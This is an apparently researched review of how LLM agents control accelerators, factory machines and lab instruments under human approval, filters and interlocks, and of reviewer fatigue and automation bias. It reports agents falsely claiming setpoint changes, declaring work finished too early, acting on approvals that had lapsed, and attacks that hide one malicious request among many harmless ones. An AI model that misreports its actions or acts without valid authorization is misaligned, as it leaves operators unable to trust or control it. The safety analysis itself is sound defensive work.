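| Range calculation | Runs a script that finds each device's smallest and largest gap | Static analysis, read-only mode |
| Scan | Runs a script that moves the magnets and measures the beam | Static analysis, operator approval, permitted channels and limits, container |
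| Plotting | Runs a script that draws beam size against gap | Static analysis, read-only mode |

The logs and notebooks cover the entire run. Only the scan can change the machine, and most of the safeguards act there.

At that step the operator approves a script, which may command 60 moves per device. This saves a lot of clicking, but a script is harder to review than a single number because the operator has to work out what its loop will do, including how it will use numbers from an earlier step.

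Suppose a sensor fault two days earlier had left one false reading of zero in the archive. The range calculation would take zero as the smallest gap, and the scan script would try to close the magnets completely. Static analysis would find nothing wrong, since the script is supposed to write to that channel. The operator might notice the zero. If not, the limit on the channel would stop the move only if somebody had set it above zero.

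The real scan ran as planned and found no significant hysteresis.

### Preparation time and error rates

Hellert and colleagues report that the agent cut preparation time by a factor of about 100, from the several hours an expert typically needs to a few minutes. They compare the agent with a typical figure for manual work and do not describe timing experts on the same task. The measurement itself takes as long as before, so the complete job speeds up by less. For example, if the measurement takes 1 hour and preparation falls from 5 hours to 3 minutes, the complete job falls from 6 hours to a little over 1, which is about six times faster.

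This one successful run of one task shows that an agent can turn a one-sentence request into a measurement on a production accelerator with the safeguards in place. It provides almost no information about how often the agent makes mistakes or how often the safeguards catch them.

Joo and Kim reported that the filter in their air-handling plant blocked 25 of 61 commands. The papers on the Accelerator Assistant and Osprey do not report how many writes the agent requested, how many the limits stopped, how many the operators rejected, or how many went to the wrong channel. If operators have rejected almost no writes, outsiders cannot tell without these numbers whether the agent is very good or the operators have stopped looking closely.

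The nearest published figure is for the channel search at the ALS, which had an average accuracy of 93% using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifteen accelerator physicists helped to write the 104 test questions. Two other facilities got similar results with different search methods. A German system found the right channel for 58 of 60 questions, and a system for a small laser in Santa Barbara got more than 90% of 30 questions exactly right.

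A 7% error rate in the search does not mean that 7% of writes go wrong. Many questions only involve reading data, and a wrong channel may be obvious to the operator or missing from the list of permitted channels. But a task can need several channels. If the gap experiment needs two searches, each with an independent 93% chance of success, both succeed in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86% of cases, which leaves 14% for the other safeguards to catch.

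A filter also has difficulty detecting that the agent has chosen the wrong channel when that channel exists, the agent is allowed to write to it and the value is in range. Gu and Zhu's guarantee has the same weakness, because it assumes that the recorded action is the one carried out on the machine.

In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met in Berkeley to discuss such agents. The report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), calls for evaluations that go beyond "anecdotal wins". The participants agreed that agents should have read-only access by default and that people should approve writes. They also want facilities to demonstrate that the AI is separate from the systems that protect the hardware.

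Loss of skill was the structural risk that worried them most. Operators who rely on automation may forget how to do the work by hand, so the report recommends training and regular drills. This matters for approval as well as for emergencies, because a physicist who has not written a scan script for three years will probably be worse at finding an error in one.

### Osprey at other accelerators

By May 2026, Osprey was in use at seven Department of Energy accelerator facilities. At the LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, it used records of earlier runs to set up an optimization program, which made the laser's pulses substantially more intense. At Fermilab, near Chicago, it compared old logbook entries with live readings and found within minutes that an earlier explanation of a fault did not match the machine's current state. Experts at Fermilab confirmed this. In the abstract for the same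 conference paper, Hellert, Wu and colleagues (2026) also mention work at the ITER fusion experiment and the Extremely Large Telescope.

The framework's developers have since retired the planning software they had written and replaced it with a general coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code, because they decided that a small team could not keep up with commercial products that change every few weeks. Each facility still controls the operator's screen, the checks and the connections to the hardware.

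The gap experiment therefore tested a planner that Osprey no longer uses. The limits and the list of permitted channels do not depend on the planner, so they should work as before. No one has published an error rate for the old planner, and any such rate would need to be measured again because the agent may now make different mistakes.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

The APS also produces X-rays, and its staff use agents on both the accelerator and the beamline instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) presents their experience and advice. Their main safety rule is that physical limits must not depend on the agent. The staff treat the agent as "a fallible operator" and do not count a prompt instruction as a safety boundary, because the model may misread or misapply it.

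The equipment's software or the control system should limit how far and how fast a motor may travel and how often commands may arrive, and should block forbidden combinations of settings. Where this is impossible, ordinary code in the tool has to enforce these limits. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. The existing machine-protection systems remain in force, and an operator can override the agent at any moment.

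Du and colleagues consider a dedicated EPICS gateway the strongest place to separate read access from write access. The gateway is a program between the agent's computer and the control system. It gives the agent access to a chosen set of channels, all read-only unless someone has opened a particular one for writing. If the agent writes a script that skips the approved tools and opens its own connection, the script avoids any checks inside those tools but still has to pass through the gateway, so it gets no extra access.

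They also recommend giving the agent large, tested actions instead of small ones. At one APS instrument, a user looked at an overview image of a sample and asked for a fine scan around the centre of a diagonal boundary. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated the centre and called a scanning tool once with those coordinates. Fixed code then carried out the low-level operations needed to acquire the image. The agent could have picked the wrong place to scan, but it did not sequence those operations.

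The same preference explains how the APS's main accelerator example differs from the gap experiment at the ALS. To measure the quality of the electron beam near its source, the APS agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing measurement routine, which scans a magnet. Osprey would also allow the agent to write the scan itself, but Du and colleagues regard an existing routine as more robust wherever there is one. A reviewer then has to check only a few parameters, because experts have already tested the code. However, this works only for tasks that somebody has already automated, and the ALS built its agent largely for tasks that nobody had automated.

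Osprey at the APS passes every tool call through a gate before it reaches the hardware. The gate filters commands, checks their scope and limits, confirms authorization and verifies the log. Most of the agent's work at the APS is read-only. In one case it searched two years of archived data to count how often each beam position monitor had dropped out, which identified the worst units for repair. In another, it triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies to trace a 60 Hz vibration in the beam and found one supply that stood out from the others. Engineers have scheduled that supply for inspection.

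### When two programs want the same machine

Limits on single commands do not prevent two programs from giving commands that are acceptable alone but conflict with each other. The APS handles this problem better at its beamlines than on its accelerator.

Many beamline instruments there can run under the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that carries out measurements one at a time. An APS tool called BAIT MCP connects agents to it. An agent can read a motor's position even during a scan, because the server handles these requests in the background. A request to move the motor needs the single slot that the scan is using, so the server rejects it. This prevents the agent from disturbing a running scan by requesting a move, whatever its instructions say.

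This protection covers only requests that go through the queue. It doesn't detect an operator who moves the motor by hand or a second program that accesses EPICS directly. Du and colleagues want a shared lock as close to the hardware as possible to cover these cases. Only the program that holds the lock could move the instrument. The lock would record its owner, expire safely if that program crashed, and let an operator take it back.

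BAIT MCP also deliberately has no approval step. Its designers leave approval to the agent software that the operator uses, because separate approval steps in each tool would be inconsistent and harder to see. But if a facility connects agent software that lacks an approval step, commands will move the hardware without review, even though both programs are working as designed.

The accelerator has no such queue. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Engineers can limit a beamline agent to the tools for one instrument, but the accelerator has no natural boundary of this kind. The APS therefore restricts writes to a list of permitted channels, sets limits for each one, and allows only a few well-defined measurements that change anything. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between two agents that try to use the same part of the machine. Du and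 colleagues say this has not been a problem with so few writes, but will need a solution as agents become more numerous and more independent.

Interrupted commands cause a related problem. If an agent requests a scan and gets no answer, the scan may still have started, and a second request could start another. Before retrying, the software should check with the program that runs the scans. Likewise, a request to cancel does not prove that anything has stopped. Du and colleagues therefore want the official record to come from the program that carried out the action, not from an agent's statement that it has finished. Such statements can be false, as when Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

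### How the agents learn from operators

People who correct an agent want it to remember the correction. These facilities generally store corrections as text or code outside the model, without retraining it. A correction can be stored as a memory, which is a note that the agent may look up later, or as part of a skill, which is a written procedure that may include tested scripts. At the APS, each skill covers a job that an experienced scientist would think of as a single procedure, such as aligning a lens. Simple actions, such as moving one motor, remain tools.

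The agent first worked out how to survey the beam position monitors, a system expert checked the procedure, and the staff then packaged it as a skill. An operator can now repeat the survey with a one-sentence request.

Stored corrections can also do harm. To take an invented example, suppose that during a gap scan an operator tells the agent that one insertion device needs 10 seconds to settle, not 5. If the agent stored only "wait 10 seconds", it might apply the rule to every device and nearly double the length of the scan. If the operator was wrong, or said 1 second by mistake, the error would affect everyone who used the procedure.

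In the process Du and colleagues recommend, the correction starts as a proposal, with a record of who made it, which device it concerns, what evidence supports it and when it applies. An expert then evaluates it, perhaps by checking how long the device took to settle in past scans. If the expert approves, the corrected procedure gets a new version number and becomes the official one. If engineers later repair the device, or the change turns out to be a mistake, the facility can roll back to the previous version. Skills that move motors or otherwise change an instrument need an additional review.

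Until then, the agent may apply the correction only within limits that people have already approved. It could wait 10 seconds in the current scan if the permitted settings allow it, but it could not rewrite the shared procedure.

The stored knowledge needs maintenance too. When somebody corrects a logbook entry, the memories and procedures based on it should be reviewed again. If five agents repeat a conclusion from the same entry, their agreement should not count as five pieces of evidence. If an operator changes a record while an agent is working from the old version, the software should reject or recheck the agent's update, even if it arrives last.

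An agent has to ask for approval again even if it has a record that an operator allowed the same scan last week. Du and colleagues want each approval to apply only to a specific target and change, and the software to check that approval again just before execution.

The accelerator teams already share a collection of skills that they validated in operation, but the planned central hub for distributing tools and skills across the APS did not exist in September 2026. Each entry in the hub is supposed to point to a fixed version of the code, and an administrator will have to approve any replacement. Du and colleagues report no measurements of whether reviewed corrections make the agents more accurate or how many bad corrections the reviewers catch.

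## Factory machines and laboratory instruments: approving one exact action

At the Advanced Light Source, one approval can cover a script that commands 60 moves for each magnet array. Other designs tie an approval to one exact command or program, so software can refuse anything that differs from what the operator accepted. How useful such an approval is depends on what the operator saw and whether the machine has changed by the time the command runs.

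### A factory design with a cryptographic approval step

In 2026, Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski published a factory design of this kind in the journal *Applied Sciences*. It connects an LLM agent to two existing industrial standards and requires human approval before the agent can act on the machine.

The first standard is the Asset Administration Shell, a common format for digital descriptions of industrial equipment. The Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA) publishes the specification, and its *Milestone for industrial digitalisation* calls the format the basis for standardised digital twins in industry. For a pump, the description might contain the maximum speed and pressure, each with a code from ECLASS, a shared catalogue of product properties. The software looks up the relevant entries and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The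 agent can then use the recorded pressure limit and is less likely to invent one.

If the recorded limit is wrong, however, it can mislead both the agent and the operator who reviews the proposal. It therefore matters who can edit these descriptions. IDTA has added a part to the specification that gives companies fine-grained control over access to them.

The second standard is OPC UA, which lets industrial machines and software communicate. A machine can offer values, which other programs read or overwrite, and methods, which are fixed procedures, such as starting a cleaning cycle, that other programs can call but not change. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) gave an LLM tools for reading and changing values, so that operators could control machines in ordinary language. Graul and colleagues let their agent act through methods, and the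 machine's controller keeps each action within its own safety limits. The agent can still choose the wrong method, but it cannot make up a new sequence of movements.

The approval step is cryptographic, and no physical action can happen without a documented human authorization. Such a step typically uses a digital signature, which the operator's device computes from the command and a secret key that the agent doesn't have. If even one digit of the command changes after signing, the signature no longer matches and the machine rejects the command.

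Graul and colleagues tested the design in a laboratory with one maintenance task and one scheduling task.

| Task | Computer processing | Total with approval | Estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 1.7 seconds | 14.9 seconds | About 8 minutes |
| Scheduling | About 15 seconds | 62 seconds | 25–40 minutes |

Approval took most of the time in both tasks, about 13 seconds in the first and 47 in the second. Each approval time comes from a single response in one scripted run. The times for doing the tasks by hand are expert estimates. The tests show that the parts can work together, but they don't measure how often the agent proposes something wrong or how often an operator would notice.

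### The survey behind the approval requirement

Graul and colleagues justify mandatory approval partly with a survey of 117 industrial employees. They report that 47% said human oversight is irreplaceable. The figure probably comes from a survey described by Żarski and Burczyk (2026) in *Employees' Perceptions of Information Systems, Automation, and IoT in Production Management*. The two publications share an author and report the same number of respondents and the same percentage.

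Żarski and Burczyk surveyed managers, specialists, machine operators and other staff at one manufacturer of railway components in April 2025. When asked whether fully automating production was desirable, 47% of respondents chose "Automation should support human work", 35% considered full automation desirable, and 18% advised against it.

If this is the source, "irreplaceable" overstates the result. Employees can want automation to support workers without believing that a person must approve every machine action, and the question did not mention AI agents. The 18% who opposed full automation presumably want people involved too, though, which would bring the total to 65%. Still, the survey measured the preferences of employees at one company. Those preferences are a reason to consult employees, but they don't show that approval prevents accidents.

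### Judging a program by its effects on the hardware

An operator can fairly easily review a request to call one method, but a program that an LLM has written from scratch is harder to review because the values that reach the hardware may not appear in the code.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a physics laboratory at Duke University. The laboratory's apparatus uses electric fields to hold a calcium ion and a charged molecule in a vacuum, while lasers cool and measure them. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control programs. Every call to the apparatus needs a token that grants permission for the exact contents of that call.

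Most tokens come from an automatic check, which has four steps:

1. Software scans the program's text for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the computer's operating system.
2. The program runs on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the real devices. This produces a list of every operation that the program would carry out on the hardware.
3. The filter compares the frequencies, voltages and other settings in this list with the limits that the operator has set for each device.
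4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token that works once. If any value is outside, it blocks the program.

Suppose a program starts at zero volts and repeats a 0.5-volt increase 30 times on a device with a limit of 10 volts. A text search such as Osprey's would find no number above 10 except the count of repetitions. The simulation would show the voltage reaching 15, and the filter would block the program.

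A person must issue the token for sensitive actions, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. For example, switching off the field that holds the ions needs a person's approval because it loses all of them and forces a full reload. Operators also issue the tokens for instruments that the simulation does not cover. The agent cannot use some hardware at all. Any program that operates the oxygen valve fails the check, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

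The simulation follows only one path through a program. Its model of the light detector always reports zero photons, so it never reaches instructions that run only when the ion glows. Checking every path soon becomes impractical, since 20 measurements with two possible outcomes each give about a million paths. Wang and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for programs whose hardware operations depend on a measurement, and the text scan rejects the ones it recognizes.

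The restriction matters little in calibration work, where the steps of each program are fixed before it starts. It would matter more in a chemical plant, where a control script may well contain a rule such as "if the temperature passes 130 °C, open the cooling valve". The simulation would have to cover both the case where the temperature passes 130 °C and the case where it does not.

### What the filter caught and what it let through

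Wang and colleagues tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get past it, and ran about 250 further tests of its internal interfaces. They used a second apparatus, at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no trapped ions. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including when the values built up over repeated steps.

It also approved all 631 scripts in a set of realistic calibration programs, with no false rejections. If those scripts were a random sample of future work, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below about 0.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to making the decision without a language model or any other probabilistic component. That makes the decisions repeatable, but it can't prevent false rejections by itself, because a limit that is too tight will reject the same good program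 every time.

The 631 scripts also covered only the kind of work that the filter was built for. A physicist may have a good reason to let the apparatus react to a measurement during an experiment, and the filter would reject any such program it detected.

The tests also found approvals that the filter's guarantee does not cover. The text scan cannot recognize every form of forbidden code, the simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and one software tool can still run files without review. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. This would block more unsafe code but could also reject harmless programs that use unlisted constructs, raising the number of false rejections above its current zero.

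The paper is inconsistent about unlisted devices. In the design, a program that uses a device without configured limits goes to a person, but in the test results, channels outside the operator's configuration pass. A laboratory that adopts the system should test this case on its own equipment.

The filter checks whether a program stays within hardware limits, so a meaningless experiment can pass it. In one task, the agent had to cancel magnetic noise from the mains electricity. It eventually kept the ion's quantum state stable for about 1.5 milliseconds, nearly ten times as long as before, but it repeatedly declared the work finished too early, and operators had to tell it when a method had reached its limit. The same model answered the underlying physics questions correctly when Wang and colleagues later asked them separately. The operators' most useful contribution here was advice, which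 they could not have given through a screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons.

### The same interlocks for agent and operator

The agent in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* uses a software key to operate the mirror-coating machine, rather than a token for each operation. The key has one of three permission levels: reading the machine's state, running recipes, or commanding devices directly. In the experiments, the agent could run recipes but not command devices outside them. The machine's control application checks each command against the key's level and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to an operator at the control panel.

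This leaves engineers with one set of interlocks to maintain. They also apply when a command reaches the machine, whereas the trapped-ion filter checks a simulation beforehand. But the permission is broad, because the person who issues the key decides once that the agent may run recipes.

| | Trapped ions, automatic token | Trapped ions, operator's token | Mirror-coating machine |
|---|---|---|---|
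| What the permission covers | One call with fixed contents | One call with fixed contents | All recipes |
| Number of uses | One | One or several | No set number |
| Basis for each decision | Limits, checked in simulation | The operator's judgement | Permission level and interlocks, checked as the command arrives |

Interlocks that are adequate for an operator may be inadequate for an agent, because an operator can also look at the machine. In the first run, the gas in the chamber failed to form the plasma that does the coating. A researcher saw this and ordered a stop. The agent could not detect the failure because its power-supply reading was out of date. In the next run, the operator forgot to load the glass. The machine has no sensor to detect whether glass is loaded, and the agent's recipe ran to the end on an empty holder.

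The paper states that the safety layer "has not been tested against deliberate attempts to break it" and describes the protections as they appear in the documentation and source code. It discloses that its lead author owns the company that sells the control software, so an independent test would be valuable. The trapped-ion filter has a longer list of known gaps, at least partly because its developers looked for them.

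### Conditions for a sound approval

European payment rules already require approvals to be specific. The code that authorizes a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes these rules and applies the same principle to AI agents. For a machine, a sound approval has to meet five conditions.

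**It names the target and the exact values.** "Open valve V-12 to 30%" is specific enough, while "reduce the pressure" leaves the agent to choose the valve and the amount. The name must also refer to the right physical device. On the mirror-coating machine, the configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, so an operator who approved "open the argon valve" would have got nitrogen. A researcher found the error before the agent's first run on the real machine, but the safety layer could not have detected it.

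**It shows the person the real effect.** Trusted software should generate the display from the command that will run, and put the agent's explanation in a separate, labelled box. If the request is a program, the operator needs to see the resulting operations, such as "V-12 moves from 10% to 30%, once". Software could create such a summary from the list that the trapped-ion simulation already produces.

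**An approval should expire.** The trapped-ion filter stores each program it has approved so that an identical copy can skip the simulation, and these stored approvals have no time limit. If an operator tightens a voltage limit on Tuesday, a program approved on Monday can still run under the old limit until somebody deletes the stored approval.

**The approval works once.** Gu and Zhu's guarantee depends on each approval being a token that an action uses up. Wang and colleagues allow exceptions. An operator's token may permit several uses and lasts across sessions until someone revokes it, which saves work on repetitive jobs. Kodathala and colleagues would allow a reusable approval only with a maximum number of uses, an expiry time, and a signed limit on any value that may vary.

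**The software rechecks the approved action against the current state of the machine.** *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the general principle commit-time authorization. The approval must be valid when the action takes effect, and the facts it was based on must still be true.

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories about problems that developers have since fixed in three agent products. In 12 cases, the software carried out an action that the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on, such as the content of a script, had changed. The advisories show that products with an approval step can fail to meet the first and last conditions, but they concern software products, not industrial machines, and cannot show how common such failures are.

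### A valve command approved at 10:00 and run at 10:20

In this invented example, valve V-12 connects a nitrogen line to a tank built for at most 5 bar. At 10:00 the line pressure is 3 bar. The agent proposes opening the valve to 30%, and the operator approves because 3 bar is below the tank's limit. The command then waits behind another job. At 10:15 a regulator fails and the line pressure rises to 7 bar. The command reaches the front of the queue at 10:20.

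Suppose the approval lasts for five minutes and includes the condition that the line pressure must be below 4 bar.

| Check at 10:20 | Result |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the command | Pass |
| Nobody has used the approval yet | Pass |
| The approval is at most five minutes old | Fail |
| The line pressure is below 4 bar | Fail |

With only the first two checks, the valve would open and the tank pressure could rise above 5 bar. The operator approved this exact command, but it is wrong for the conditions at 10:20.

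In this case either of the last two checks would have stopped the command, but each also covers situations that the other misses. If the regulator had failed at 10:01 and the command had run at 10:02, the approval would not yet have expired, so only the pressure check would have stopped the command. The expiry time gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to list. For example, if a technician had opened the tank for maintenance at 10:10, the line pressure might have stayed at 3 bar, and only the expiry time would have stopped the command.

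The software that checks the pressure needs a current reading, unlike the stale one on the mirror-coating machine. It should also check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a second operator approves the same command at 10:17, knowing that the pressure is 7 bar and planning to isolate the tank first, but withdraws the approval at 10:18. A program that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second was given for a pressure of 7 bar. Both checks would pass, although neither approval is valid. Santos-Grueiro sets the same requirement and gives a similar example with a support ticket.

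The check and the action should also happen together. The pressure in a pipe can change between the two, and software can't lock it as it would a database record. The best place for the last check is therefore the machine's own controller, immediately before it moves the valve. An OPC UA method could include this check by taking the approved pressure limit as an input. The pressure could still rise after the valve opens, so ordinary interlocks and pressure relief remain necessary.

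Leaving the recheck to the agent would be risky. Santos-Grueiro gave five models software tasks in which an approval could become invalid before the action, and told them the authorization rule. When nothing alerted them that the approval had become invalid, all five usually acted anyway, even where they could have discovered the change by looking. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models but worked less well for Qwen and Gemma. When the receiving service did the check, it refused actions that had lost their approval, whatever the agent did. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

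After a refusal at 10:20, the agent can submit a new request, and the operator will see a line pressure of 7 bar. If the connection fails just after the software sends the command, the valve may already have moved, as with the interrupted scans at the Advanced Photon Source. On the mirror-coating machine, even a successful reply means only that the machine has accepted the request, and an interlock may still block the action. The software should treat the approval as used and read the valve's position before anyone asks for another approval.

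### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody used the operator's key to authorize a particular command. An investigator must also know that nobody else had access to the key before concluding that the operator personally authorized it. The signature shows that the operator understood the command only if the display was accurate and the operator read it. Kodathala and colleagues note that a person can approve a harmful action even when the display describes it accurately.

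*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* describes a mistaken approval that looked reasonable. Each of the first mirrors consists of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair should be 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent used the laboratory's calibration data to calculate deposition times of 31.26 seconds for each ruthenium layer and 133.43 seconds for each carbon layer. An earlier recipe by a human expert used 31 and 133 seconds. The machine's validator found no errors in the agent's recipe.

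An expert asked to approve this recipe would have had good reason to do so. But the machine was now depositing carbon about 30% faster than the calibration data indicated, and the layer pairs came out 20% too thick. X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the error, and the agent used them to correct its recipe. The next two mirrors missed the target by 2.3% and 0.8%.

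## How much human reviewers catch when requests are many

Reviewers can miss visible errors as well as hidden ones like the error in the first mirror recipe. An engineer who relies on human approval needs to know how many requests a reviewer can handle and what share of the bad ones they stop.

### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that each request draws on. The paper studies a safety filter that scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately and the rest go to a person, so a lower threshold means more requests.

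The test set contains 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. To estimate how much reviewers disagree about risk, Turan had an LLM label the same actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

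The filter did poorly on these cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send nearly every safe one to the reviewer too. The result then depends on the reviewer, whom Turan also simulated. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2,

where n is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

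If the filter sends too few requests, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The formula has no term for rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers. It also makes reviewing everything the best policy whenever the total number of requests stays below the reviewer's capacity, C. For example, a rested operator with a capacity of 25 would have no trouble reviewing ten approval requests in a shift.

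Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, such an attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With a filter that sends 26%, the attack fails until there have been about 100. In a plant, a faulty sensor could cause a similar flood of requests without any attacker.

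### What people caught in software work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures from real people doing software work. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers waited until partway through a coding session, then replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a kind of safety filter, blocked 89% of the same commands.

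The decline fits Turan's assumption about fatigue, but fresh testers caught only 17%, slightly less than the 20% Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not the 83% that testers missed while fresh, so sending them fewer requests would not have helped much.

A second check can also add little. The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

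The testers may have had little reason to care, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the study while announcing that the classifier would replace approval requests by default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Human review can fail because there are too many requests or because a request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

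People who get too many requests may stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Osprey has a mode that switches off all approvals, so staff at an accelerator facility could also bypass review.

### Control-room experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily and discount information that contradicts it. An operator may overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or act on wrong advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

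Wrong advice is the main risk for someone who approves an agent's proposals, and it seems to be worse than losing the advice altogether. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people a diagnostic aid for a simulated process. After several correct diagnoses, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong one. Accuracy fell much further in the group that got wrong advice.

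In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how often people follow automated advice. They trained 56 engineering students in Berlin to look after a simulated space-capsule life-support system whose valves and sensors could fail. Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 got diagnoses from an automated aid, and some versions of the aid also recommended or carried out the repair. They warned these 42 students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

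Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the error, so an event log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. But they had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error.

The aid still helped on average. Students who had it diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. Even counting the fault it misdiagnosed, students with the aid got roughly 98% right, against 91%. But plants require human approval to catch the machine's mistakes, and the aid made students much less accurate when it was wrong.

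Seeing the aid fail once can help people catch its later errors. In a similar experiment with 88 students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010, *Misuse of automation*). But the kind of failure seems to matter. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), trainees who had experienced faults that the aid failed to report later overlooked fewer such faults but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Reviewers of an LLM agent should therefore practise on proposals that are plausible but wrong.

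*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to reduce automation bias, including exposing people to failures, have had little success, and that more accurate automation increases the bias. Reviewers at a plant that switches to a better model may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms sorted by priority, and the third also had on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early and recommended what to do. With two simpler faults, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the third group. The third fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off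 a flood of alarms, and the AI did not significantly improve how well people controlled the plant during it.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people with and without AI on the same simulated plant. Those with AI reported a lower workload but were less aware of the plant's situation. The abstract reports greater awareness, which contradicts this group comparison. Both groups recovered the plant about equally well. Eye tracking showed that people with AI concentrated on its suggestions more than on the written procedure. Abbas and colleagues treated those suggestions as correct and scored people partly on how closely they followed them. Amazu and colleagues did not measure whether people detected wrong advice either, so the older Berlin experiments remain the better guide to that.

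Operators have more experience than students, and experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82% to 46%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so. People can also be too sceptical of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both the general public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A plant operator with this tendency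 would turn down good proposals.

### Keeping the skill to take over

An operator who rejects a proposal may have to run the equipment by hand. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is difficult. Automation leaves people to monitor the process, which they do badly, and to handle emergencies, which require skills that fade without practice. Operators get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable.

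At the end of the Berlin experiment in 2012, all the students worked without an aid again. Those whose aid had carried out repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while the other aided students had improved. Manzey and colleagues regard this as weak evidence, but these students had used the aid for only two hours. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a larger effect in education. Students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, which hid their dependence on it, but in an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never used it.

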